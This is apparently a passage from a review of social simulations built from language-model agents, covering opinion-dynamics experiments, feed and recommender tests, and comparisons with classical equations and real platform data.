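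Cost still limits the scale of simulations, even with cheaper models. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) used a simple design in which an agent reads ten posts and decides whether to share something. They ran 500 agents for 5,000 steps with most of their base models, but only 200 agents for 2,000 steps with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini because of the model's cost.

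### From a platform to a city

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) places its agents in a simulated city built from real road maps, with employers, a bank and a government that collects taxes. Each agent has needs, ranked from hunger up to personal growth, and ratings from 0 to 10 for six emotions. An agent that lacks company might message a close friend or go to a café. Messages pass through a "supervisor", which can filter them or block users as a platform's moderators would. Researchers can therefore study online messages alongside events such as a hurricane or a new welfare payment.

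Piao and colleagues ran more than 10,000 agents, each averaging 500 interactions per day. Many of these involve the environment, and ordinary formulas handle much of that work. To choose a café, for instance, the program scores each one by dividing its attractiveness by its distance raised to a power, and the agent's chance of going there is proportional to that score. If the power is 2, a café twice as attractive but twice as far away as another gets half the score, so an agent choosing between the two goes there one time in three. The formula avoids a model call and makes agents unlikely to choose distant cafés.

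This breadth requires many assumptions. The agents' needs follow the hierarchy proposed by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, so when hungry agents neglect their friends, the result partly repeats his theory. The economy has no unemployment or wage bargaining, which limits what it can show about a policy such as a basic income.

The successor, AgentSociety 2, is a general toolkit, while the original remains available for city simulations. GitPedia's *AgentSociety* (2026) lists version 2.5.4, from June 2026. The developers' package page for AgentSociety 2, *A modern, LLM-native agent simulation platform for social science research*, describes agents assembled from "skills" such as memory, needs and planning. The language model reads a short description of each skill and picks which ones to run. Researchers can also assign frequent, simple calls to a cheaper model. Both features should save money,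 but they make agents harder to compare, because one agent may consult its memory before acting while another in the same situation does not.

### Scenarios in a settings file

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, borrows the Game Master from tabletop role-playing games. Agents describe in ordinary language what they are trying to do, and the Game Master, usually a language model itself, determines what happens. Agents can therefore attempt things that no programmer anticipated. But the world's rules then depend on a model's judgement, and Piao and colleagues doubt that environments built this way are realistic or objective.

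SiliSocs, the software behind the Social Simulation Sandbox, keeps a Game Master but connects it to an ordinary program that imitates Twitter or Reddit, or to a real Mastodon server. Researchers describe the agents, the network and the platform in a settings file, usually without writing code. They can schedule surveys of the agents during a run and give different agents different base models. The developers have tested it with more than 5,000 agents running at once. Version 2 has its own engine, and connecting it to Concordia is optional.

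A settings file shows other researchers what was tested, but it can also hide decisions. In SiliSocs, for example, a researcher can have a language model write each agent's formative memories. This gives the agents rich backstories with little effort, but those backstories may influence what the agents post, even though the researcher did not choose them and may never have read them.

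## What do simulations show about how opinions change?

Opinion dynamics, the study of how people influence one another's opinions, is much older than language models. Its classical models represent opinions as numbers and use equations to describe how they change. These models are still useful for judging the results of newer simulations because they make a few firm predictions that the behavior of agents arguing in words can contradict.

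### Three ways to average

In the simplest model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the group's current opinions, including their own. For example, five people might hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, where 0 is complete opposition to a proposal and 1 is complete support. If they all give everyone equal weight, they all hold 0.5 after one step. Other weights can delay agreement or move it away from 0.5, but the group still agrees eventually if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and everyone gives some weight to their own opinion.

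Real groups often go on disagreeing. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of 1990 allows for this by attaching people to their first opinions:

new opinion = α × (weighted average of the group's opinions) + (1 − α) × first opinion

Here α is a person's openness to influence, from 0 to 1. With α at 0.5 and equal weights, the five people settle at 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.75, each halfway between their starting opinion and the group's average.

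The third model is bounded confidence, the rule HiSim applied to its ordinary users, who ignored views too far from their own. In the form that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, each person takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance *e*, their own included. A small change in *e* can make the difference between lasting division and full agreement:

| Step | Opinions with e = 0.25 | Opinions with e = 0.35 |
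|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.23, 0.5, 0.77, 0.9 |
| 2 | no further change | 0.17, 0.28, 0.5, 0.72, 0.83 |
| 3 | | 0.31, 0.31, 0.5, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 4 | | 0.38, 0.38, 0.5, 0.62, 0.62 |
| 5 | | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

With the smaller distance, the person at 0.5 is too far from everyone else to influence them or be influenced by them, and the group immediately settles into three camps. With the larger one, the person at 0.5 influences the people at 0.2 and 0.8, who move toward the middle and draw the two outermost people after them. Without the person at 0.5, the other four would split into pairs at 0.1 and 0.9 and stay there, even with *e* at 0.35.

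In all three models, nobody can end up outside the range of opinions the group started with, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers being averaged. So a group whose members already agree will never change its opinion.

### Agents that drift towards the facts

That limit does not apply to language-model agents. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had groups of ten agents discuss 15 subjects on which the truth is known, such as whether global warming is a hoax. The base model was GPT-3.5. Each agent had a persona with a name, age, job, political leaning and starting opinion. At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and responded. A second language model then scored the response from −2 (strongly against the claim) to 2 (strongly in favour).

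The agents' opinions started evenly spread, with an average of 0. When the claim was false, the final average across the 15 topics was −1.33, so the agents had mostly come to reject it. When the claim was true, the average rose only to 0.52. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training makes the model more likely to refute false claims than to endorse true ones, but they did not test this. Opinions also moved closer together, with their standard deviation falling from 1.49 to between 0.6 and 0.7 in the main version of the experiment.

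In one run, all ten agents began by strongly supporting the claim that global warming is a hoax. Under any of the three classical models they would have kept that opinion, since none of them had heard a dissenting view. They finished at an average of −1.3. In a control condition, agents exchanged no messages and reported their opinions ten times, and they also moved towards the truth. Much of the apparent persuasion in the main experiment was therefore probably the base model returning to what it had learned in training.

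Chuang and colleagues slowed the drift by telling some agents to show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs. In the strong version, agents were told they would "completely dismiss information that contradicts" their beliefs. The final spread for true claims was then higher, at 1.52. The researchers describe this as fragmentation and note that it matches the older equation-based models. But 1.52 is almost exactly the spread the agents started with, so on this measure the prompt did little more than preserve the initial disagreement. Studies across the field share the problem of working out how much of a result comes from the agents themselves when the prompt practically told them to produce it.

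The results also held with GPT-4 and Vicuna (another language model) and with 20 agents. But every topic had a right answer, so the experiment could not distinguish a tendency to move towards the truth from other influences on the agents' opinions.

### Agreeing that the ship is the same, and that it is different

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had agents discuss whether Theseus's ship is still the same ship after its crew replaces every part during a voyage, a question with no right answer. The team, which included YSocial's developer Giulio Rossetti, created 140 agents without personas and gave each an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and another replied that it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. The second agent's opinion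 could then move by at most one point. The simulation ran for 30 rounds of 140 exchanges each.

The team ran the debate with two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The statement under debate was either that the ship is still the same ship or that it is completely different. Both populations came to agree with whichever statement they received, whether their starting opinions were evenly spread or split between the two extremes. Under bounded confidence, two camps at opposite ends of the scale would never have merged.

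The third starting point had no agents who agreed with the statement: 101 strongly disagreed, 20 disagreed and 19 mildly disagreed. Mistral's agents still drifted into mild or firm agreement, but Llama's mostly settled on "disagree" when the ship was the same and "strongly disagree" when it was different. The Llama results contradict the paper's discussion, which describes agreement as the outcome whatever the starting conditions.

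Agents may converge on agreement because they defer to whoever is speaking to them, which researchers call sycophancy, or because they favour the statement itself. The preprint proposed both explanations. The journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), rejects sycophancy and attributes the convergence to agents being easier to persuade towards the statement than away from it. The preprint's data mostly support the later explanation. Mistral's agents usually accepted arguments from those who agreed with the statement and resisted arguments from those who did not. Llama's agents, in the evenly spread population, accepted almost anything, which looks like deference. But deference alone would have moved agents down the scale as often as up, leaving them near the middle. They gathered at "agree", so they must also have favoured the statement.

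Cau and colleagues also checked the persuading agents' statements for logical fallacies, using a classifier trained to recognise 13 kinds. It labelled nearly half of the statements as resting on irrelevant premises and many others as appeals to authority. After reading a fallacious argument, Llama agents changed their opinion 72 to 77 per cent of the time in the first two starting conditions and 50 per cent in the third. For Mistral agents, the rates ranged from 45 to 68 per cent.

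These figures do not show that fallacies persuade, because the paper gives no comparable rate for sound arguments. An agent that accepts nearly every argument will also accept fallacies. The debates were also more repetitive than the number of exchanges suggests. In the population whose opinions began at the extremes, only about 22 per cent of the statements by Mistral's persuading agents were unique.

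### How much of the change is persuasion?

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, set out to measure these pulls separately. They ran five-round discussions between two agents on 12 statements, on topics from climate change and abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi. They ran every pairing of five starting opinions 25 times per statement, for a total of 7,500 discussions with each of six base models. After each round, they asked the agents for their opinion of the statement and of its negation. An agent with a settled view should give opposite answers, while one that tends to agree with any statement will agree with both.

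They then fitted an equation to the changes in opinion. Its two main terms are:

expected change = α × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + β × (model's view of the topic − own opinion)

The first term is the effect of the conversation. The second, the topic bias, pulls the agent towards a position that usually resembles the base model's output when it has not been assigned an opinion. Two smaller terms represent the tendency to agree with any statement and the effect of the opinion stated first. All four effects weaken as the discussion goes on.

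It is easy to mistake topic bias for persuasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.2, β is 0.3 and the model's default position is 1.5 on a scale from −2 to 2. An agent at −1 talks to a neutral partner at 0. The conversation moves the agent by 0.2 and the topic bias moves it by 0.75, so it ends at −0.05. An observer would see the agent become nearly neutral after talking to a neutral partner, but the partner caused only about a fifth of the change.

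In the real data, the topic bias alone explained more of the change than any other single term, for all six models. Most of the movement happened in the first round or two. The models differed a good deal in other ways:

- Llama 3.1 8B had a strong tendency to agree with any statement, about as large as its topic bias.
- Mixtral, and a variant of it called DolphinMixtral, had the same tendency to a lesser degree.
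- GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast had almost none.
- Qwen 2.5 7B leaned slightly towards disagreeing.

Agents running on GPT-4o-mini and Grok changed their opinions least. The conversation tended to affect them more than the topic bias did, which sounds more lifelike, but it accounted for a large share of only a small change. Grok's agents hardly moved closer together in opinion.

The topic bias also helps explain a disagreement about whether the classical models fit agents' debates. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites a study by He and colleagues in which models' debates were "largely consistent with Friedkin-Johnsen", but finds that this is true only for some model families. In those, each agent is pulled toward the opinion it started with, as the equation assumes. In others, agents are pulled toward a different position, and opinions can move outside the starting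 range. Chuang's climate sceptics behaved in this second way, as if they were being pulled away from their assigned personas and back to the base model's opinion.

### Why agents agree, and what might stop them

The way companies train these models is probably part of the explanation. After a model learns to predict text, people usually rate its answers, and it is trained further to produce the kind they prefer. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of this method, argues that it can encourage sycophancy, because assuming that the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. However, the same training usually rewards accuracy too. In a simulation, the "user" is another agent, and the model may treat it just as politely. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier work in which models trained this way sought consensus even without a persona.

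DolphinMixtral's makers fine-tuned it on data filtered to remove this sort of alignment, but it still tended to agree with the statements Brockers and colleagues gave it, and this tendency faded more slowly than in the other models. Training for politeness is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of the agreement, although DolphinMixtral may have kept some tendency to comply from being trained to follow instructions.

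Another likely cause is that the agents in these debates share one base model and its biases. When two agents drift towards the view those biases favour, they also drift towards each other, which looks like one convincing the other.

Personas do not seem to prevent convergence. Chuang's agents ranged from strong Democrats to strong Republicans and still converged. Changing the base model alters the result, since a population of Llama agents would behave quite differently from a population of Grok agents, but it replaces one shared tendency with another. Separate studies by Chuang, Cau and Brockers and their colleagues compared base models, but each debate used only one model. Mixing models in a debate would better test whether a shared model causes the convergence, although Brockers and colleagues point out that the results would be harder to interpret.

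In the experiment closest to a mixed debate, Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of Mixtral, one for each level of opinion about climate change, each on 725 real Telegram messages. The agents then kept to their assigned opinions better. The version that strongly disagreed that climate change matters was pulled towards disagreement, which did not happen with any of the unmodified models. The conversation also seemed to have more effect, though the evidence for this is weaker. Fine-tuning looks like a more promising remedy than a longer persona, but the experiment covered only one topic and one base model.

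### A population that splits

Agents do not always reach consensus. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, simulated 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussing party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion. Each agent's persona consisted only of an opinion on a five-step scale from left to right, and 40 per cent started neutral. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, tried to persuade another agent, and updated its opinion after reading the messages it received. It could also stop talking to a partner, and the program then assigned it a new one at random.

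By the end of the simulation, the share of neutral agents had fallen to 22.5 per cent on party allegiance, 5.1 per cent on abortion and 0.4 per cent on gun control. The rest had split into left and right camps, and between about half and nearly nine-tenths of interactions took place within a camp. Piao and colleagues found similar patterns with GPT-4o, Llama 3, ChatGLM and DeepSeek-V3.

The agents seem to have stayed divided because they could choose their partners. When the researchers replaced the agents' own network with a random or unchanging one, a single camp came to dominate. In bounded confidence models, too, division survives only if people can avoid hearing one another. Having to list reasons for their opinion in every round may also have contributed, since it is likely to make agents more attached to that opinion. Piao and colleagues did find that agents who became more extreme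 had accumulated more supporting arguments.

The base model's political leaning was visible here too. The left camp was larger at first, so the researchers paired agents who already agreed and let them talk once. Right-leaning agents occasionally switched sides after these conversations, but left-leaning agents never did. The researchers then had agents check each message and opinion against their current position and rewrite it if it was inconsistent. After this change, the two camps became roughly equal. The instruction is milder than Chuang's confirmation bias, but it also helps agents keep their positions, so the balance between the camps partly reflects the prompt.

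Piao and colleagues measure polarisation as the average distance from neutral, which would give the highest possible score to a population that unanimously held one extreme view. The sizes of the two camps are therefore better evidence than the score that their agents split. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring how extreme opinions are separately from how far apart they are.

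### Agreeing on a word

People can reach agreement without persuading one another. Drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road, for example, because each benefits from doing what the others do. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues studied such conventions using the naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents independently pick a word from a short list. They get a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. Each agent remembers its past rounds and uses them to guess what its next partner will say. No agent sees the whole population or knows that the goal is a common word.

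Small populations of agents nevertheless settled on a single word. This is less surprising than the consensus about Theseus's ship, because the game rewards matching. The more interesting result, as summarised in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, is that a population could settle on a word its members were unlikely to choose when acting alone. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Because it may appear only when agents interact, researchers cannot rule out bias in a simulated population by questioning agents one at a time.

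A committed minority, whose members never change their choice, can also overturn a convention. *The emergence of consensus*, a primer on the classical models, explains that in most of them a consensus otherwise lasts for ever. In DeGroot's model, one person who listens to nobody but influences everybody, directly or through others, will eventually bring the whole group to their view. The naming game requires a larger minority, because a lone dissenter keeps losing and gives others little reason to follow. Once the minority is large enough, agents meet the new word so often that switching becomes the better choice, and the rest of the population can change quickly.

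Ashery and colleagues found that committed minorities could overturn conventions among language-model agents too. For comparison, they cite experiments in which groups of people playing a similar game switched to the minority's convention when the minority reached about 25 per cent. Real-life estimates of this tipping point vary far more, from 0.3 per cent for some changes in language to 30–40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership. Because the range is so wide, almost any tipping point in a simulation would resemble some human case, so a match would be weak evidence that the agents behave like people. The finding also concerns arbitrary choices, and people may be less willing to give up a political belief than to switch to a new word.

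### Forecasting real users' opinions

Unlike these experiments, Berjawi and colleagues' study compared each agent's opinions with those of a particular person, using their copy of a Twitter network. They used two sets of tweets, one about COVID-19 and one about the 2020 US election, and scored each user's opinion on a given day from −1 to 1 by how positive or negative the user's tweets were. They took the agents' attributes and starting opinions from the first 70 per cent of the period, and the simulation forecast the remaining 30 per cent without any new data. The base model was Mistral-7B. They also used the classical equations to make the same forecast on the same network.

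The table gives the average gap between forecast and real opinion for each user, so lower figures are better.

| | COVID-19 (about 700 agents) | US election (about 500 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.309 | 0.312 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.329 | 0.352 |
| DeGroot | 0.412 | 0.352 |
| Language-model agents without their attributes | 0.380 | 0.299 |

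The language-model agents had less than half the error of the best equation. They also came closer to the real variance of opinion, so they did not converge on a consensus as Chuang's and Cau's agents did. Their advantage in matching the overall distribution of opinions was small enough to be due to chance.

The last row suggests that the improvement came mostly from the agents' attributes. Without them, the agents did worse than bounded confidence on COVID-19 and only slightly better on the election. The attributes include the user's typical emotions, stubbornness and past opinion, most of which the equations never received. A fairer comparison would give the same information to a conventional statistical model. Language also played a limited part in the forecast. Agents saw their neighbours' changing opinions as numbers, but the neighbours' posts stayed fixed at what they had written earlier,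 so the agents read no new arguments.

Berjawi and colleagues report that the simulated average followed even short-term swings in the COVID-19 data, which they link to policy changes and the news. But the agents received no news during the forecast, so it is unclear how they could have predicted those swings. Mistral-7B, released in 2023, may have already learned about the events of 2020 from its training text. Testing it on events after its release would rule this out, as choosing newer communities did for SimReddit.

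The forecast is also limited to tone, which is an imperfect guide to opinion. Someone who writes furiously about vaccines would count as negative whether they were defending or attacking them. Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose checking the scores against opinions labelled by people. Until someone does, the result is best read as a good forecast of how positive or negative these users' tweets would be.

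## What do simulations show about feeds and platform rules?

In most of the debates described so far, the program or the researcher decided which agents met. On a social media platform, the recommender controls many of these encounters. If swapping one recommender for another changes a simulation's results by more than chance would explain, the feed has changed how those agents behave. Showing that it would change people's behaviour in the same way requires evidence from people.

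### Three feeds for the same 500 agents

In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) ran 500 agents on three versions of a platform. They based the personas on Twitter users who had answered the American National Election Studies, a large survey. The agents used GPT-3.5. For about one simulated day, they shared real news stories from 1 July 2020 and liked or commented on one another's posts.

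The first feed showed agents the most popular posts from the 30 accounts they followed, which tended to share their politics. The second showed the most popular posts from everyone. The third, a "bridging" feed, ranked posts by how many likes they got from the party opposing the author's, so a Republican's post rose only if Democrats liked it. Perspective, the Google service that YSocial also uses, scored the posts for toxicity. The percentages below are converted from the paper's index of cross-party contact.

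| Feed | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 6% | 2% |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 67% | 41% |

Opening the feed to everyone brought the parties into contact but also made the conversation nastier. Agents replied to posts that upset them, and the replies pushed those posts higher in the feed. The bridging feed produced the most contact and the least toxicity. Some of the contact was built in, because a feed that selects posts the other party has liked will almost inevitably collect more such likes. The comments and toxicity scores are better evidence, since the ranking used neither. Still, only 30 per cent of the agents had liked or commented by the end, and a single day is too short to show whether the benefit would last.

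### A platform with three actions

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simpler platform and let its follower network grow. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked one of 500 agents at random and showed it ten posts and ten news headlines. The agent could write a post about a headline or repost someone else's post. If it reposted, it then saw the author's short biography and follower count and decided whether to follow them.

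The personas again came from ANES, with each answer turned into a sentence. The survey asks people to rate parties and public figures from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A rating of 90 or more became "You love" that party or person, and 10 or less became "You hate". One persona is a Californian data analyst who is "a strong Democrat", loves Joe Biden and journalists, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. A language model added details such as occupations and hobbies and wrote the biographies that other agents saw.

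In five runs with GPT-4o-mini, this platform developed three familiar problems:

- **Partisan sorting.** Only about 8 per cent of follower links crossed party lines.
- **Unequal attention.** The top tenth of agents had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts.
- **Amplification of extreme voices.** More partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09).

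The link between partisanship and follower numbers was very weak. The correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers. Llama and DeepSeek models produced the same broad patterns.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic feed included a simple one. Half of the ten posts shown to each agent came from accounts it followed. The other half came from accounts it didn't follow, and posts with many reposts were more likely to be chosen. The version without that preference tests their conclusion better.

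### Six attempts to repair it

Larooij and Törnberg tested six changes that other researchers had proposed. Four altered how the feed chose the five posts by strangers, and two hid information. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Version | Followers of the most-followed agent | Reposts of the most-reposted post |
|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | 243 |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 |
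| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | 181 |
| Favour empathetic, well-reasoned posts | 168 | 180 |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 |

Showing the newest posts first had by far the largest effect on inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Much of the inequality had depended on the feed's preference for popular posts, which gave those posts extra readers. Partisan sorting did not decline, so it did not depend on that preference.

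The chronological feed also strengthened the correlation between an agent's extremity and its influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more when the posts around them are ordinary. The correlation could also have risen because this feed greatly reduced the overall variation in followers. A correlation measures the advantage of extreme agents relative to that variation, so if the variation halved and the advantage stayed the same, the correlation would double from 0.11 to 0.22. In either case, the finding concerns who attracted followers and reposts, and is not evidence that the agents wrote more extreme posts.

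Favouring posts with few reposts reduced inequality less and had no measurable effect on sorting or on the advantage of extreme agents. Favouring posts from the other party changed almost nothing, because agents kept engaging with their own side.

The fourth change is also called bridging, but it used Perspective's scores for qualities such as reasoning and empathy, whereas the 2023 version counted likes from the other party. It was the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention, and it raised the share of cross-party links from 8 to 13 per cent. One of the five runs of the basic platform also reached 13 per cent, so the increase could be partly due to chance. Attention also became slightly more concentrated on a small group of high-scoring posts.

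When follower counts were hidden, agents followed 81.5 per cent of the authors they considered, up from 73.6 per cent, apparently because they had been using the counts to judge who mattered. Hiding biographies lowered the figure to 68.5 per cent. Neither change had much effect on sorting, inequality or the advantage of extreme agents.

Larooij and Törnberg made the changes stronger than a company plausibly would, so they treat the effects as upper limits on what real platforms could achieve. This holds only if agents are at least as responsive as people. An agent prompted to hate the other party may ignore a change that would influence a real user.

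### The same platform with milder personas

Michailidis and colleagues, who include Törnberg, tested the personas directly. They used the same simulator and removed three kinds of statement in turn: the lists of loves and hates, the party label, and the 2020 vote. The agents kept their general ideology ("slightly liberal"), the issues they considered most important, and their demographic details. They ran each version ten times.

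The agents were polarised before they interacted. In questionnaire ratings, agents with full personas favoured their own party over the other by 15 points more than the survey respondents they represented did. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats in the same way.

On the platform, agents with full personas formed almost no cross-party links, even when the feed favoured posts from the other party. Removing the loves and hates from the personas made little difference. Removing the party label as well made the largest difference, and with all three kinds of statement gone, the share of cross-party links came close to the 21.5 per cent that an earlier study found among US legislators on Twitter. Partisan agents' advantage in attracting reposts also shrank. Removing the statements only from the public biographies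 had little effect, so the agents sorted by party mainly because of their own instructions and much less because of what they learned about others.

No version matched all the human data. Agents without the loves and hates rated the parties much as the survey respondents had, but still followed almost nobody from the other side. When Democratic agents did form realistic numbers of cross-party links, the agents' ratings were less partisan than those of the people they were based on. The comparison networks are also unusual, since they consist of legislators and of users who follow politicians. Coming closest to 21.5 per cent is therefore not enough to make a persona realistic.

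Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how survey answers are turned into prompts. A survey records a position on every question, including those the respondent rarely thinks about, and the persona makes each answer an instruction that always applies. The agents were just as divided by party when their prompts included an unrelated statement, "You love soccer" for half of them and "You hate soccer" for the other half.

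These results undermine the larger conclusion of *Can We Fix Social Media?*, that partisan sorting may be rooted in the architecture of social media. Most of the sorting disappeared even though the architecture stayed the same. The chronological feed's effect on inequality seems more reliable, because it comes from breaking a feedback loop between popularity and visibility that has little to do with politics. But Michailidis and colleagues did not measure inequality, and they used only two of the feeds. Bridging might work better or worse among agents that have not been told whom to hate.

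### Do recommendations polarise agents?

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) compared recommending new contacts with recommending posts, among 100 agents discussing remote work. In one version, the researchers added 200 connections to the initial 250 or so before the discussion started. In the other, they left the connections unchanged and showed each post to four extra agents. Both versions raised a typical post's audience from about five agents to nine. The program chose the new contacts or extra readers either by the Jaccard rule, which YSocial also offers, or by a method that accounted for similarity of opinion.

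The study measures polarisation as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, so the highest possible value is 1. After 200 posts, polarisation averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. The largest increase came from showing posts to extra readers with similar views.

Part of this effect was due to more conversation. When the researchers stopped each run at the same total number of post readings, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. The base models' behaviour helps explain why more reading might push agents apart. In a separate test of single exchanges with three models, agents that read an opposing message moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases. Even a more moderate message from their own side made them more extreme about a fifth of the time. However, very large numbers of recommendations sometimes produced less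 polarisation than moderate numbers.

*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) used YSocial to simulate debate around Italy's 2022 election. Its 100 agents had party leanings and activity levels taken from real Twitter data. The study compared YSocial's default feed, which favours popular posts from followed accounts, with a random one. Each combination of feed, starting network and base model ran ten times for 21 simulated days. Opinions on subjects such as immigration and nuclear power generally drifted towards neutral under both feeds.

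This simulation was a weak test of the feed. The agents began either with no connections or with everyone following everyone. The default feed ranks friends above strangers, but a fully connected network has no strangers. Composta and colleagues also acknowledge that 21 days may have been too short for the recommender to have its full effect.

The default feed seemed to make replies within political coalitions more realistic. Composta and colleagues compared how often supporters of each of four coalitions replied to their own side in the simulation and on Twitter. With the smaller base model and an empty starting network, the typical correlation was 0.85 under the default feed and 0.6 under the random one. But with only four coalitions, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and about 91 per cent of the runs in the whole experiment fell short.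 Replies between coalitions matched the Twitter data less well, with typical correlations of 0.17 to 0.4.

The disagreement over polarisation is hard to resolve because the two studies used different base models, topics and rules for updating opinions. Less obvious settings can also affect results. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), personalised and chronological feeds produced about the same amount of activity when each active agent was limited to 12 actions per round. With a looser limit, agents on the chronological feed averaged 15.6 actions, and those on personalised feeds took more. The original limit had restricted both groups and hidden the difference.

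*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports a similar sensitivity in a simulated echo chamber, where polarisation depended on which agents were best connected. It recommends the strictest checks for studies of platform changes, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a forecast.

### Would people respond in the same way?

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* compares a simulation of adding more news to feeds with a similar experiment on people. The simulation used OASIS and 13,835 agents, each reading 40 posts at a time. Replacing two of the 40 posts with verified news raised news from 1.1 to 7.6 per cent of everything the agents liked, shared, commented on or followed. Replacing four raised it to 12 per cent.

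The human comparison is an experiment on YouTube in which researchers nudged the recommender towards news. Each percentage point of news added to the feed raised the share of news in what people watched by 1.36 points. The equivalent figure for agents was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The two-post figure is very close to the human one, but the four-post version is nearer to the amount of news the YouTube users received, and there the agents' response was about 18 per cent weaker. Liking a post is also a rather different sign of interest from watching a video. The result supports the direction of the effect and, more loosely, its size.

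The same study shows how a feed can affect agents for reasons that may not apply to people. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised news to 40.8 per cent of engagement, far more than adding extra posts did. In the unmodified feed, 70 per cent of engagement went to the first three posts, and a post in first place did equally well whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas an agent receives all 40 posts in one prompt, and language models use some parts of a long prompt more than others. To tell whether agents respond to a post's rank in the feed or to its place in the prompt, researchers would have to vary the two independently.

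Experiments on real platforms also complicate the simulation-based case for chronological feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, similar to the findings of a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Neither switch significantly changed partisanship or how much people preferred their own party to the other.

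Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Larooij and Törnberg's agents had no follows left over from an earlier feed, because each run used the same feed from the start. Their chronological version therefore resembles a platform that never had an algorithm more than one that has just turned it off.

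The X experiment could not test the simulations' most secure result, the fall in inequality. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers does not noticeably alter who is famous on X, because everyone else's feed stays the same. A direct test would require a platform to change the feed for a whole community and count followers afterwards.

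## How closely do simulated communities match real ones?

Outside researchers can rarely change a feed for a whole community, but they can compare a simulation with records of what a real community did. No simulation will match in every respect, so modellers often judge one by its operational validity, meaning whether its output is accurate enough for its purpose. A tool that helps designers imagine trolls needs only plausible trolls, but a simulation of how a new feed would affect hostility should start with roughly the right amount of hostility in the right places.

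A simulated community can produce believable posts and still differ from a real one in how much each member posts. For example, two forums might each have 1,000 people and 1,000 posts, but in the first, ten people wrote 300 of the posts, while in the second nobody wrote more than two. A reader who saw a single thread could not tell which forum it came from, yet a limit of two posts per person would remove at least 280 posts from the first forum and none from the second. In a simulation, how posts are distributed among users depends heavily on the settings.

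### Thirty simulated months on Voat

Tomašević and colleagues tested the operational validity of their YSocial simulation of v/technology, Voat's technology forum, meaning whether its overall activity, network and language resembled the forum's. They didn't expect any agent to match a particular user. They ran the simulation 30 times, whereas most studies in the field report a single run. Each run covered 30 simulated days, and they compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the forum's archive.

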